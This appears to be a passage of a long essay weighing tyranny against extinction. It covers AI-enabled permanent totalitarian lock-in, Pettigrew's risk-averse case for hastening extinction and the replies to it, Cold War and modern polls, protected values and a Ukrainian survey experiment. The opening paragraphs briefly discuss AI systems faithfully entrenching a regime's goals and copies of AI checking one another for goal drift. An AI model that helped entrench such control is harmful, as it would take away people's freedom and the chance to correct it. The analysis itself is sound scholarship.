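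This is an argument about what would be possible, not a prediction. It assumes that engineers can build AI systems that reliably pursue the goals they are given, a problem that remains unsolved. It also assumes that the regime has no rivals strong enough to overthrow it. Bostrom had suggested to Caplan that a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology might let one country subjugate all the others. Caplan thought this highly implausible, because modern communications would spread the breakthrough before its inventors could exploit it.

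80,000 Hours takes the possibility of a locked-in totalitarian regime seriously but does not consider it particularly likely, since the regime would face serious technical challenges and resistance from its citizens and the rest of the world. Competition is another obstacle, because if several powers survive, each will be under pressure to drop any practice that weakens it, even one its founders strongly wanted to keep. A regime could resist that pressure only if there were a world government, if all the powers coordinated closely, or if defence were so much easier than attack that weak states could ignore strong ones.

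Evolution is another reason to doubt that a tyranny could last forever. If its subjects reproduced biologically, the regime would have to prevent them from becoming any better at resisting or subverting it over tens of thousands of generations. At 25 years per generation, 10,000 generations is 250,000 years, so this objection hardly applies to a tyranny that lasts 10,000 years, or 400 generations. A state that controlled reproduction, as Caplan imagined, could also breed its subjects for obedience.

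Experiments could narrow this dispute by testing whether AI systems keep the goals their developers gave them after long use and repeated retraining, and whether copies that check one another catch any changes. If goals drift despite every precaution, r is higher than Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's argument suggests. But even ten years without drift would be weak evidence that goals could stay fixed for a million years.

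### When caution favours extinction

The calculations so far have used expected value, but many people are more cautious and would take a certain gain of 49 over an even chance of 100 or nothing. The philosopher Lara Buchak has defended a theory that allows this preference, called risk-weighted expected utility.

Suppose the future is worth +1 with probability 0.7 and −1 with probability 0.3. Its expected value is 0.7 − 0.3, or 0.4, which is comfortably better than extinction's 0. In Buchak's theory, a person starts from the worst outcome, because they are sure to get at least that, and adds the possible improvement after shrinking its probability. A fairly cautious person might shrink the probability by squaring it:

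−1 + (0.7² × 2) = −1 + (0.49 × 2) = −0.02

The future is now slightly worse than extinction, because the bad outcome has a weight of 0.51 even though its probability is 0.3. This gamble is the same as submitting, in the earlier model, to a tyranny that is as bad as freedom is good and has a 70 per cent chance of ending. Someone who went by expected value would submit to avoid certain extinction if that chance were above 50 per cent, but someone who squared the probability of the good outcome would need a chance above about 71 per cent.

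The philosopher Richard Pettigrew applied this reasoning to the whole future of humanity in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (2024). Longtermists think the most urgent priorities are those that affect the very long run, so many of them want to reduce the risk of extinction. Pettigrew imagined a donor choosing between a charity that lowers the risk of extinction by one in 100,000 and one that works towards a painless extinction, raising the risk by the same amount.

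He put the probability of extinction within a century at one in 100. He gave a billion years of extraordinary happiness a one in 100,000 chance, and a billion years of equally extreme misery, perhaps with most people enslaved by a small oligarchy, one in 10 million. He assigned nearly all the remaining probability to a middling future. By expected value, the donation to prevent extinction is worth about a billion years of very happy human life.

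Pettigrew then considered donors who raise probabilities to the power of 1.5 or more. A power of 1.5, which is milder than squaring, makes an even chance of creating 100 happy lives worth about as much as creating 35 for certain. The happy future then gets a weight of about 3 in 100 million and the miserable one about 15 in 100 million. The miserable future counts almost five times as much, although it is a hundred times less likely, so for such a donor it is better to hasten extinction.

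Pettigrew also argued that even people who are not cautious might have to agree. Suppose the host of an indoor party during the Covid-19 pandemic can pay for either better food or better air filters. The host would take the risk and buy the food, but most of the guests would prefer the filters. Pettigrew thinks the host should buy the filters, because a decision that could harm others should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. Since most people dislike risk, he concludes that a decision about everyone's future should be cautious too.

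Pettigrew offered the argument as a challenge to longtermism, not as a recommendation to hasten extinction. He thought its conclusion must be wrong but could not say where the argument failed.

The argument requires some chance of a future worse than extinction. If t can never be below 0, no amount of caution can make extinction the better choice, because every other outcome is at least as good. Caution can then favour survival. Suppose tyranny would be permanent and t is 0.5. Someone who goes by expected value would accept up to a 50 per cent risk of extinction to stay free, but someone who squares the probabilities would accept only about 29 per cent. So two equally cautious people could take opposite sides on the old slogans because one thinks tyranny is worse than extinction and the other thinks it is better.

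Pettigrew's result also depends on the very happy future being extremely unlikely. If that future had a probability of one in 10 and the miserable one had one in 1,000, their ratio would be the same as Pettigrew's. But with the power of 1.5, their weights would be about 3.2 and 0.15 per cent, and the same donor would want to prevent extinction. Pettigrew found that his result held at any initial probability of extinction, but could reverse if art, science and similar achievements made the happy future more than about 2.5 times as good as pleasure alone. Better forecasts of very good and very bad futures would therefore matter more here than better forecasts of extinction.

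### The replies to Pettigrew

In *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, a reply to Pettigrew in the same issue of The Monist, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) doubt that people should adopt the risk attitudes of everyone they affect. Pettigrew had used the example of a hiker leading a roped group in bad weather, who should turn back if some of the others are cautious. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think it is more natural to explain this by saying that people should not expose others to serious harm without their consent. This also explains why it seems fine to give someone a raffle ticket instead of its value in cash, even if the recipient might be cautious about money.

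Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's explanation fits both cases well, but it does not solve the problem. Future people cannot consent to the risk of being born into a permanent tyranny, so a duty not to harm people without their consent might also count against letting humanity continue. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh claim only that such a duty explains the intuitions better, not that it exists.

They also point out that present choices affect which people will exist and how cautious those people will be. They imagine someone who can have a child now or in ten years. A child born now would be equally likely to have a very happy or a very unhappy life and would grow up cautious. A child born later would certainly have a satisfactory life but would grow up to love risk. Either choice turns out to be wrong by the attitude of the child it produces, because the cautious child's attitude favors waiting and the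 risk-loving child's favors the gamble. This is a serious difficulty for the claim that everyone must be cautious on behalf of future people, but it does not affect a donor who is cautious on their own account.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh offer that donor a different objection, that Buchak's theory can give strange advice. They suppose that all civilisations, on this planet and a neighbouring one, will become dystopias with probability 0.3 or utopias with probability 0.7. If a utopia is worth 100 and a dystopia −100, a person who squares probabilities values that gamble at −2 on a single planet, so they would rather each planet were empty. Humanity could end itself now and leave the other planet alone. Or it could wait for a technology with a 50 per cent chance of preventing civilisation there as well, and then end itself.

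Waiting seems better for someone who thinks the gamble should not happen anywhere. But it leaves a 15 per cent chance of a dystopia on the other planet, a 50 per cent chance that both planets are empty and a 35 per cent chance of a utopia, and the theory values this at:

−100 + (0.85² × 100) + (0.35² × 100) = −15.5

Going extinct now is worth −2, so the theory recommends it, even though this gives up the chance to prevent a gamble the theory rejects. Someone who only wanted to prevent suffering would wait, because waiting halves the chance of a dystopia on the other planet. Avoiding suffering and avoiding risk are therefore different reasons for preferring extinction, and they can lead to opposite decisions.

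Their most practical reply is that there are better ways to avoid a miserable future. People who fear permanent totalitarianism can work to prevent it directly. However cautious they are, it is better to reduce that risk by making a good or middling future more likely than to reduce it by the same amount by making extinction more likely. Voluntary extinction would need everybody to stop having children, so a real attempt would probably involve war, engineered diseases or reckless AI development. Each could leave survivors in a worse world, perhaps under the tyranny the attempt was meant to prevent.

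This is a strong answer to a donor who can choose between many causes, but it is less help to a government that has received an ultimatum and has no time left to prevent tyranny by other means. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh acknowledge in a note that their argument does not rule out that extinction sooner would be better than extinction later if those were the only options. They deny that people have only those options, just as Hook and Kennedy denied that people had to choose between being red and being dead.

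## What people have chosen when asked

Hook and Kennedy could respond to the slogans by describing a policy that avoided both outcomes, but pollsters asked ordinary people to choose between them. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, Gallup asked the British public, "Would you rather be Red than dead?" Time reported that 31 per cent chose Red, 21 per cent preferred nuclear war to Communist rule, and 48 per cent refused to answer.

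### The polls of 1961

Time's short report gives no sample size or interview dates, but the refusals to answer matter more than either. In a sample of 1,000, chance alone would move the 31 per cent who chose Red by about three points in either direction. But the true share who preferred Red could be anywhere from 31 per cent, if none of the people who refused preferred it, to 79 per cent, if all of them did. Among those who answered, 60 per cent chose Red and 40 per cent chose war, but those figures describe the whole sample only if the people who refused would have split the same way.

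Their reasons were probably mixed. In the same poll, 81 per cent put their faith in a summit meeting, so many may have thought, like Kennedy, that neither outcome was necessary. Others may have had no opinion, or not wanted to share one with a stranger. Time itself called the question "loaded".

About one person in eight thought Berlin was worth a nuclear war, while 21 per cent preferred such a war to Communist rule. So at least 8 per cent preferred nuclear war to Communist rule but did not think Berlin was worth one. The two views are consistent, because losing Berlin would not have put Britain under Communist rule.

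Gallup also asked what "you" would rather be. Most people would take that as a question about their own death, so the poll is weak evidence of what people thought about extinction.

A poll in the United States reportedly found much more support for war. According to a web exhibit on Cold War civil defence, 82 per cent of Americans polled during the Berlin crisis preferred a nuclear war to communism. The exhibit doesn't give the pollster, wording or sample, or connect the figure with Gallup, so its origin is unconfirmed.

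If the figure is genuine, how the pollster treated people who would not choose could explain part of the gap between the two countries. Leaving out the British refusals raises support for war from 21 to 40 per cent, which cuts the gap from 61 points to about 42. Americans also had more reason to hide a preference for Red. The same exhibit includes a 1949 Georgia bill that required all state employees, including teachers, to sign a loyalty oath. A Georgia teacher might well have hesitated to tell an interviewer that she would accept communism.

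Better-documented surveys suggest that few Americans wanted to start a war to get rid of a Communist government. *The Cuban Missile Crisis and U.S. Public Opinion* (Smith, 2003) collects polls from before, during and after the crisis. In September 1962, a month before it began, Gallup asked 1,701 people whether the United States should invade Cuba, and whether sending troops would probably lead to all-out war with Russia. Just over half expected all-out war, and 19 per cent of them still wanted to invade, compared with 36 per cent of those who did not expect it. So only about one American in ten favoured an invasion and thought it would probably lead to all-out war.

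This counts against using the 82 per cent as evidence that most Americans were eager for war. It does not refute the figure, because leaving Castro in power meant that Cubans, not Americans, would live under Communism.

### What people thought a nuclear war would do

Many Americans who preferred nuclear war to communism would not have thought they were choosing death, let alone extinction. For *The Fallout Protection Booklet*, Berlo, Bettinghaus and colleagues (1963) interviewed 3,514 people by telephone in eight American cities in December 1961. Four out of five agreed that law and order would return a little while after an attack. Only 11 per cent thought an attack would destroy morale so badly that the country could not rebuild. The researchers warned that their sample did not allow statistically rigorous estimates for the whole population, though similar questions in national surveys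 drew much the same answers.

A minority did expect something close to extinction. Of those interviewed, 39 per cent agreed that an atomic war would destroy all food and all ways of producing it, so that even people in shelters would soon die. People in this survey might therefore have meant different things by nuclear war, from several terrible years to the death of everyone.

People's answers can change with how likely they think they are to survive, even if their values stay the same. Imagine someone who cares only about their own life and expects to live as freely after a war as before it, if they survive. They should prefer war to permanent tyranny if t is below their estimated chance of surviving the war. With t at 0.3, they would choose war if they thought that chance was 50 per cent, but tyranny if they thought it was 5 per cent.

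Britons had reason to be gloomier than Americans about surviving a nuclear war, because Britain was small and crowded and had many likely targets, but the polls only partly show that they were. Time reported that 3 per cent of Britons thought they had a good chance of living through an all-out nuclear war. Lyons writes in *Facing Fear in America* that several months after the missile crisis, Gallup found that 5 per cent of Americans rated their chances as very good, and another 37 per cent rated them "just 50-50". The 3 and 5 per cent figures hardly differ, but Time gave no British figure for even odds, where any difference between the countries would probably show up.

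Some Americans also expected their country to stop the missiles. *The American Public and the Fallout-Shelter Issue* (Levine and Modell, 1964) summarised 1,828 interviews carried out in early 1963 in nine towns and city districts in the north-eastern United States. Levine and Modell were startled to find that 71 per cent believed the United States could successfully defend itself against a nuclear missile attack. Most of these people either trusted in deterrence without naming any particular means or referred to existing defences. Choosing "better dead than red" might have seemed to them to carry hardly any risk of death.

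### Attitudes that depend on the question

Levine and Modell asked people for their overall opinion of fallout shelters twice, before and after a series of questions about whether nuclear war would happen and what it would do. Opinions were more favourable the second time. The respondents had learned nothing new about shelters, but they had spent several minutes thinking about war. More people would probably choose Red over Dead if a pollster first asked them about bomb damage than if the pollster first asked about Soviet labour camps.

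Some answers in Berlo and colleagues' survey also seem to conflict. In it, 89 per cent agreed that people have a duty to live as long as they can, but 27 per cent agreed that life after an attack would be such a savage struggle that it would not be worth living through. These figures add up to 116 per cent, so at least 16 per cent of the sample must have agreed with both. A person can consistently believe in a duty to endure a life that is not worth living. But if asked to choose between Red and dead, that person might choose Red if the interviewer had just mentioned the duty, and death if the interviewer had just described the struggle.

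People are most open to such influences when they have rarely thought about a subject, and many Americans seem not to have thought much about either danger. The Harvard Crimson's *Not Many Worry About War* described a mid-1950s poll of 6,500 Americans, directed by a group under the Harvard sociologist Samuel Stouffer. Only 8 per cent worried most about war and other world problems. Few were concerned about Communism, and almost none of those few had any idea what a Communist was. If a pollster had asked them to choose between Communism and death, they would have answered without much thought.

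### How the fear of communism changed

The share of people who would choose Red also depends on how bad they think Communist rule is, and Americans' views of it grew harsher between 1973 and 1982. Smith's *American Attitudes Toward the Soviet Union and Communism* compiles surveys in which the National Opinion Research Center at the University of Chicago asked Americans which of four statements came closest to their view of Communism as a form of government. In 1973, 44 per cent chose "the worst kind of all". That share rose in every later survey and reached 61 per cent in 1982, while the share who thought Communism was all right for some countries fell from 25 to 12 per cent.

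Hardly any of these Americans had lived under a Communist government, so they were mostly reacting to events and news reports. Between 1973 and 1982, the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan and relations between the superpowers worsened, but daily life in Moscow did not worsen nearly as much as the change in opinion might suggest. If people's estimates of t moved in the same way, a poll about red or dead would have given different results in the two years even if feelings about dying had not changed.

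The series is still only a rough guide to t, because it compares Communism with other governments, not with death. Someone could call Communism the worst form of government and still think life under it was well worth living. The ranking could also change without any change in t, for instance if memories of fascism were fading.

Opinion of the Soviet Union moved even more. In Smith's compilation, the share of Americans who rated Russia unfavourably fell from 91 per cent in September 1954 to 30 per cent in July 1973, then rose to 73 per cent by January 1980. The wording varied a little between surveys, but not enough to explain swings of that size. A poll from 1961 was taken at one of the worst moments of the Cold War, so it doesn't establish a lasting American view of tyranny.

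The evidence for the 1980s is less direct. In a Roper poll of September 1981, also in the compilation, 34 per cent of Americans thought Russia wanted global domination and would risk a major war to get it. Another 35 per cent thought it wanted domination but would not take that risk. People who agreed with Hook about Soviet aims were therefore divided over his prediction that Soviet leaders would avoid a war they were not sure of winning. Americans' willingness to fight for other countries depended on the country. Smith reports that support for defending key allies such as Western Europe and Japan rose steadily from the early 1970s until 1980, but fewer than 10 per cent of Americans wanted to send troops if the Soviet Union invaded Poland.

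*Public mood*, a Foreign Affairs article on American opinion about nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union, found that most people opposed communism but did not want to be assertive with the Soviets. Adomeit (1984) noted that a significant majority of West Germans believed the Soviet Union wanted to dominate Western Europe, but this does not show how much risk of war they would have accepted to prevent it.

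People choosing between the slogans also had to guess how long Communism would last, and many guessed badly. A paper published by the National Archives in Washington mentions a poll from June 1989 in which two-thirds of respondents disagreed that "communism is dying out". The Berlin Wall fell five months later, and the events of that autumn surprised nearly everyone. In the model's terms, these respondents may have set r too low, which would make resisting look better than it was.

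### How bad people think extinction is

In more recent experiments, researchers have asked people about extinction itself. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, studied about 2,500 people in Britain and the United States. They began with a survey of 183 Americans, of whom 78 per cent said human extinction would be bad. The rest, a surprisingly large minority, chose "not bad", though that does not mean they would welcome extinction.

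The main experiments tested Parfit's prediction about his three outcomes. The researchers dropped the word "peace", which has pleasant associations, and lowered the deaths in the middle outcome from 99 to 80 per cent to make recovery more believable. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80 per cent of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. The researchers counted anyone who chose the second difference as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

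In the British sample, only 23 per cent found extinction uniquely bad, so Parfit was right about most people. Schubert and colleagues suspected that participants were thinking about the victims rather than the future that extinction would prevent, so they varied the question for other groups. They asked one group about catastrophes that killed zebras and another about catastrophes that made people sterile but killed nobody. They reminded a third group that humanity could have a long future if some people survived, and told the last that survivors' descendants would live for a very long time in a world without war, crime or depression.

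| Version of the question | British public | American public | Oxford students | People focused on reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People die, no further information | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras die | 44% | 35% | not asked | not asked |
| People become sterile | 47% | 29% | not asked | not asked |
| Reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | not asked | not asked |
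| A very long and very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The percentages cover only participants who gave the expected ranking. That excluded a third of the Oxford students who saw the basic version, so their 37 per cent comes from just 65 people. The group in the last column was also small, at 71 people in all. The researchers recruited them through an effective altruism newsletter and social media groups, and they named existential risk as their most important cause.

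A one-paragraph reminder roughly doubled the share of the public who found extinction uniquely bad. This suggests that many participants had not thought of Parfit's argument about future generations, rather than having rejected it. The zebra version fits that explanation, because people presumably feel less for each dead zebra and so pay more attention to the loss of the species. The sterility result is less secure, because the difference from the basic version was clear in Britain but could have been due to chance in the American sample.

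The promise of a very good future had the largest effect. Schubert and colleagues concluded that people care about how good the future would be as well as whether there is one. That is plausible, but participants in this version were also told that humanity would recover after losing 80 per cent of its people, while those given the reminder were told only that recovery was possible. Some may have changed their answer because losing 80 per cent seemed less frightening if recovery was certain. A version that guaranteed recovery into an ordinary future would separate the two explanations.

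Participants' expectations about the future also fit the researchers' conclusion. In the first survey, people who expected a better future tended to consider extinction worse (a correlation of 0.51, fairly strong for this kind of question). If that holds for bad futures too, people who expected a permanent dictatorship would find extinction less bad than people who expected freedom would.

None of these experiments tested that directly. Schubert and colleagues included a utopia but no tyranny, and compared extinction with a disaster that people could recover from. A new experiment could easily fill the gap by asking one group to choose between extinction and a world dictatorship that lasts a century, and another group to make the same choice with a dictatorship that lasts forever. If few people in the first group chose extinction but many in the second did, participants would be putting most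 weight on lock-in. If the answers hardly differed, participants would probably be reacting to the word "dictatorship". The researchers would also need to describe daily life under the regime, because otherwise each participant would imagine a different one.

*How important is the end of humanity?* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2024) reports six studies with 2,541 people in the United States and China. Participants considered preventing extinction a global priority, but did not rank it above all other issues. A revised version, *Beliefs about the end of humanity*, covers five studies with 2,147 people, who thought extinction prevention deserved far more resources.

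Schubert and colleagues' 183 Americans had given preventing extinction a higher priority. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant that funding this work was as important as funding other areas of government such as health care and education, their average answer was 5.4. But that survey asked several questions in a row about extinction, which may have made it seem more urgent than it would in a list of everyday problems. Coleman and colleagues' result is probably closer to how people would vote on a budget. Their result also means that a majority who want to prevent extinction might still object to losing much freedom for it, since freedom may be among the things they rank higher.

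### What answers reveal about conduct

In the early 1960s, Americans could act on their opinions about nuclear war by preparing for an attack, but few did. In Berlo and colleagues' survey, 52 per cent agreed that parents have a duty to protect their children by building a fallout shelter. Yet only 1.4 per cent had one, according to Gizmodo's *How Americans of the 1960s Really Felt About Nuclear Fallout Shelters*, which draws on the same study. Levine and Modell reported a similar gap in a national sample. About six in ten people who had an opinion favoured shelters, but only 12 per cent of the whole sample had taken any action to prepare for an attack, including those who had only stored some supplies or picked out a room.

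These people may have been sincere. Two-thirds of Berlo and colleagues' respondents thought shelters cost more than most families could afford, and three-quarters said they would take one if the government built it free. It is easy to agree that parents have a duty, but harder to pay for a garden shelter that may achieve little. It is also easy to say "better dead than red" to an interviewer, and the speaker knows that the government will not fire a missile because of it.

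Fear did not change behaviour much even when the danger was close. During and just after the missile crisis, the National Opinion Research Center interviewed 547 people in two Illinois communities. Smith reports that 65 per cent had thought about the atomic bomb or fallout in the previous week, but only 4 per cent had done anything for their own safety or survival. Perhaps they trusted the president to avoid war, or saw nothing useful to do. Either way, their behaviour alone would have wrongly suggested that the bomb was not on their minds.

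The same crisis also came closest to a public decision about real nuclear risk. On 22 October 1962, Kennedy announced a naval blockade of Cuba and warned of worldwide nuclear war. Within hours, Gallup questioned 553 adults who had heard the speech, and 84 per cent approved of the blockade. A month earlier, Gallup had asked what the United States should do about Cuba, and only 10 per cent had suggested bombing, invasion or other belligerent action. So a large majority accepted some risk of nuclear war to get the missiles out, although few had wanted to attack. This is the position of someone who thinks extinction is worse than tyranny but will run a limited risk of it to stay free, a view that neither slogan expresses.

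Part of that support was probably loyalty to the president at a frightening moment. Kennedy's approval rating had fallen to 61 per cent by mid-October and was 74 per cent a month later. Some of the same people might have supported negotiations just as readily. Their answers a month earlier would have been a poor guide to what they would support, because they could not know what he would propose or how dangerous the situation would become. Asking people whether they would rather be red or dead leaves out even more, including who is threatening whom, how likely war is and what else the government could try. Ukrainians who were asked about resistance after Russia's 2022 invasion did not have to imagine most of these circumstances.

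## Why some people refuse to trade freedom for lives

In July 2022, five months after Russia's full-scale invasion, most Ukrainians in a survey experiment rejected plans that ended with a Russian-controlled government in Kyiv, and the number of deaths under each plan made little difference. Dill, Howlett and Müller-Crepon (2026), in *Do Ukrainians still prefer self-defense against Russia at any cost?*, repeated the experiment almost three years into the war and got much the same result. These respondents do not fit the earlier model. Psychologists have long studied people who say they will not trade one thing for another, often by asking about forests and endangered species, and they disagree about whether to believe them.

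### Protected values and taboo trade-offs

*Protected Values* (Baron and Spranca, 1997) defines protected values as those that people resist trading off against other values, particularly money. Baron and Spranca think these values come from rules about actions, so a person objects to taking part in a transaction and not only to its results.

Such a rule makes people insensitive to quantity. *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (Baron and Leshner, 2000) reports that people who treat forests as a protected value tend to say that destroying a large forest is no worse than destroying a small one. They also say they should not buy shares in a company that destroys forests, even if the purchase would change nothing. A political equivalent would be refusing to inform on a neighbour to the secret police, even if someone else will.

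In *Taboo Trade-offs*, the anthropologist Alan Fiske and the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that people asked to put a price on their children or on their loyalty to their country are offended by the question as well as confused by it. Some of the Britons who refused to tell Gallup whether they would rather be red or dead may have felt the same.

But most people would be just as offended by a price on human life, so a choice between freedom and lives puts two protected values in conflict. Baron and Leshner asked 52 people to imagine being president of the United States and having to cut one of two programmes, such as famine relief or the enforcement of civil rights laws. When people had said they would protect both, they still thought in about two-thirds of cases that neither cut would be morally wrong. In 23 per cent of cases they said that choices like this can always be avoided, compared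 with 12 per cent when neither programme was protected. Kennedy likewise said that the choice between being red and being dead could be avoided. He may have been right, but people seem more drawn to that answer when they find both losses unthinkable.

### A refusal, a high price or a signal

Someone who says that nothing could make them give up their freedom may mean it. They may also be willing to give it up in exchange for more than anyone has offered so far, or they may want an enemy to believe they never would.

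A person who really refuses to trade will give the same answer at a thousand deaths and at a million, while someone with a high threshold will give in once the number is large enough. In the earlier model, someone who sets t at −0.5 and r at 0.6 will accept up to a 60 per cent risk of extinction to avoid tyranny. They would resist at 10, 30 and 50 per cent and submit at 70, so a pollster who stopped at 50 would mistake them for someone who never submits.

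If the refusal is a signal, what people say will depend on who is listening. Baron and Leshner note that negotiators often claim to have protected values as a ploy. As the stakes rise, a bluffer has more reason both to sound immovable in public and to back down once the enemy calls the bluff. But people can also mean what they signal. In an article for the Library of Social Science (2018), the anthropologist Scott Atran argues that sacred values both show which group a person belongs to and drive people to make sacrifices regardless of the likely outcome.

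Many people who refuse an everyday trade-off would accept it on good enough terms. Baron and Leshner asked 49 people whether they would approve a genetically engineered wheat that might, for example, kill one in every million people who ate it or wipe out a wild plant. Some said the wheat was unacceptable if it did any harm, or even if it did none. Yet in 43 per cent of the cases where people said this, they approved the wheat when the benefit was certain and the chance of harm was one in ten million. They approved it in about 8 per cent of these cases when the chance of harm was one in ten.

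Someone who thought the harm infinitely bad, as Schell thought extinction was, could not consistently do this. Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues doubt that infinite value is a coherent idea. In another experiment, Baron and Leshner varied both the amount of harm and its probability, and people with protected values responded to both, which suggests that the participants were not just treating one in ten million as zero.

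Baron and Leshner also asked people to think of a benefit that might justify breaking their rule. In the groups that did this for half of the questions, the share of protected values on those questions fell from 48 to 34 per cent, and hardly changed on the others. Baron and Leshner concluded that protected values are "strong opinions, weakly held". That describes the values people stopped treating as absolute, but most of the protected values remained protected. The participants were mostly students, who spent a few minutes answering questions about issues such as dolphins and child labour for a few dollars. People under attack have much more reason to think about their answer.

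### The Ukrainian experiment

Dill and colleagues surveyed 1,160 Ukrainians in late July 2022, in the regions that Russia was not contesting. They asked each person to imagine that President Zelensky was considering strategies for the next three months of the war, then showed them pairs of strategies and asked them to choose one from each. The researchers randomized each feature of the strategies so they could measure how much it changed people's choices.

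Between December 2024 and January 2025, they surveyed another 2,580 people. Half saw the original version, and the other half saw one with a longer period and higher costs.

| Feature of the strategy | Original version | Higher-cost version |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 3 months | 1 year |
| Civilian deaths | 6,000, 12,000 or 24,000 | the same |
| Military deaths | 6,000, 12,000 or 24,000 | 40,000, 80,000 or 160,000 |
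| Risk of a Russian nuclear strike | 0, 5 or 15% | 5, 10 or 45% |
| Territory recognised as Russian | none, Crimea, or Crimea with Donetsk and Luhansk | the same |
| Political outcome | full autonomy, neutrality, or a Russian-controlled government | the same |

The political outcome mattered most. In 2022, people were 36 percentage points less likely to choose a strategy if it led to a Russian-controlled government rather than full autonomy. By the winter of 2024–25, the gap was about 31 points. When people could reject a Russian-controlled government, 79 per cent did so in 2022 and 76 or 77 per cent later, depending on the version. Opposition to giving up land weakened more. Conceding all three territories made people 20 points less likely to choose a strategy in 2022, but only about 12 points less likely in the later survey.

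Higher costs changed people's choices much less. When two strategies differed in territory or political outcome, each of the cost features had an effect of less than 6 points in the later survey. The costs affected choices much more when the strategies offered the same territory and political outcome. People did care about deaths, but mostly chose on that basis only when freedom and land were not at stake. Raising the highest nuclear risk from 15 to 45 per cent increased the effect of nuclear risk by only 4 points.

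This is good evidence that no consequence of resisting that Ukrainians thought realistic would have made most of them accept Russian control. It is weaker evidence that they would have resisted whatever the consequences. In an Asia Times article, Dill, Howlett and Müller-Crepon calculated how bad the consequences would have to be for people to reject them as strongly as they rejected a Russian-controlled government. It would take about 12 million more civilian deaths, more military deaths than the country had people, or the certainty of a nuclear attack. The researchers concluded that Ukrainians refused categorically. But 12 million is 500 times the highest number of civilian deaths that anyone in the survey considered, and a nuclear attack could become certain, so the Ukrainians' refusal may have had a very high limit.

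Dill and colleagues also tested whether greater harms deterred people less when a strategy promised a better outcome, as they would expect if people judged whether the harms were proportionate. They found no such pattern. But someone who simply subtracted the harms from the benefits would not show it either, because they would count each death equally whatever the outcome. Asking about millions of deaths would be a better test, but it might be cruel in a country at war.

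Signalling is probably a small part of the explanation, because people entered their choices on a tablet without the interviewer's involvement. They may still have hoped that their government or its allies would notice the results. People who had suffered more from the war were somewhat more willing to concede territory and autonomy, but no more sensitive to the number of deaths. This finding came particularly from the east and the areas Russia invaded first, so suffering may not fully explain it.

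These findings do not show what Ukrainians would choose if the alternative were human extinction. The highest death tolls in the survey added up to 184,000, about 0.4 per cent of a population of 44 million. The survey also included a risk of a nuclear strike, but most of the world would survive one. As in Patrick Henry's case, those who died could win freedom for others. The survey also did not describe Russian control as permanent or include an estimate of how many people it would kill. Ukrainians knew of killings and other abuses in the occupied areas, so some may have rejected Russian control partly to save lives.

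### Offers that made people angrier

People who reject a compromise because the offer is too low should become more willing to accept as the offer improves. Ginges, Atran and colleagues tested this in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (2007) with 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. All of them opposed compromise on the issues in the study, but only some refused it whatever the benefit to their people. These absolutists made up 46 per cent of the settlers, 54 per cent of the students and around four in five of the refugees.

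Each person read one of three versions of an imaginary peace deal, chosen at random. In one experiment, the basic deal required the settlers' side to give up 99 per cent of the West Bank in return for peace. The second version added a billion dollars a year from the United States for a hundred years. In the third, the Palestinians instead gave up their claim to a right of return, which was sacred to them. This concession had no practical effect, because Israel would not take in any refugees under the basic deal either.

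The material benefit reduced anger and support for violence among people who were not absolutists, as an economist would expect, but increased both among absolutists. In two of the six experiments, the benefit was a life of peace and prosperity without fear of the other side's violence, rather than money, and this also backfired. An enemy who offers people safety in exchange for their freedom could therefore make some of them more determined to fight.

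The symbolic concession had the opposite effect on absolutists. Settlers' odds of expressing intense support for violence fell by three-quarters, and refugees' odds of saying they would feel joy at news of a suicide attack fell by nearly half. The evidence that it lowered settlers' average support for violence was weaker. The concession did not seem to make people more confident that the deal would work, so they were apparently responding to the gesture itself.

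Ginges and colleagues were partly answering researchers who had called such values "pseudosacred" because people gave them up so easily in laboratory experiments. If people were only holding out for a better offer, getting one would not have made them angrier. They might instead have been trying to show that nobody could buy them, which would give them more to prove when the bribe was larger. The results also show that absolutists would soften their opposition if the other side gave up something equally sacred.

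It is unclear what comparable concession a totalitarian government could make. Israelis and Palestinians could each recognise the other's claim and keep their own institutions, but a state that tries to control thought could not recognise its subjects' right to think freely without ceasing to be totalitarian. The deals were also hypothetical, and Ginges and colleagues measured what participants felt and said rather than what they did.

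### People who would destroy much to win

Some people go beyond refusing to submit and would do almost anything to defeat an enemy. Althaus and colleagues, in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, define ideological fanaticism by three traits that reinforce one another:

- absolute certainty about both facts and morals
- a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them"
- a willingness to use any means, including brutal violence

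They regard fanaticism as a matter of degree and think its most dangerous form requires high levels of all three. They do not count strong moral conviction as fanaticism, and give the example of Martin Luther King Jr., whose views were radical for his time but who stayed open to evidence, worked with people of other races and opposed violence.

By this definition, the Ukrainian survey gives no reason to call the people who rejected Russian control fanatics. It measured the losses they would accept for their own country, not what they would do to Russians. Finnis, Boyle and Grisez allowed no exceptions to their rule against killing innocent people, but that did not make them fanatics. A fanatic is absolute about winning, and so may accept even human extinction if the enemy dies too.

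Althaus and colleagues surveyed 1,084 people in six countries about punishment. Between 11 and 14 per cent of respondents in the United States, Britain and Pakistan, and 19 to 25 per cent in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, gave all three of these answers: that if hell did not exist, we should create it to punish evil people with extreme suffering forever; that evil people should suffer unbearable pain "forever"; and that at least 1 per cent of humanity deserves this. If the sample was split evenly, each country had about 180 respondents, and 12 per cent would be only about 22 people.

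Asking about the same idea in several ways should remove many careless answers. But none of the questions is about whether people would risk their own lives, or anyone else's, to defeat an enemy. Someone who believes in hell might also take the first question to be about God's justice, not about a government building such a place. The figures are therefore a poor estimate of how many people would act like fanatics, but they are more relevant to how bad a tyranny could be. If people with these wishes ran a permanent tyranny and acted on them, t could be far below 0.

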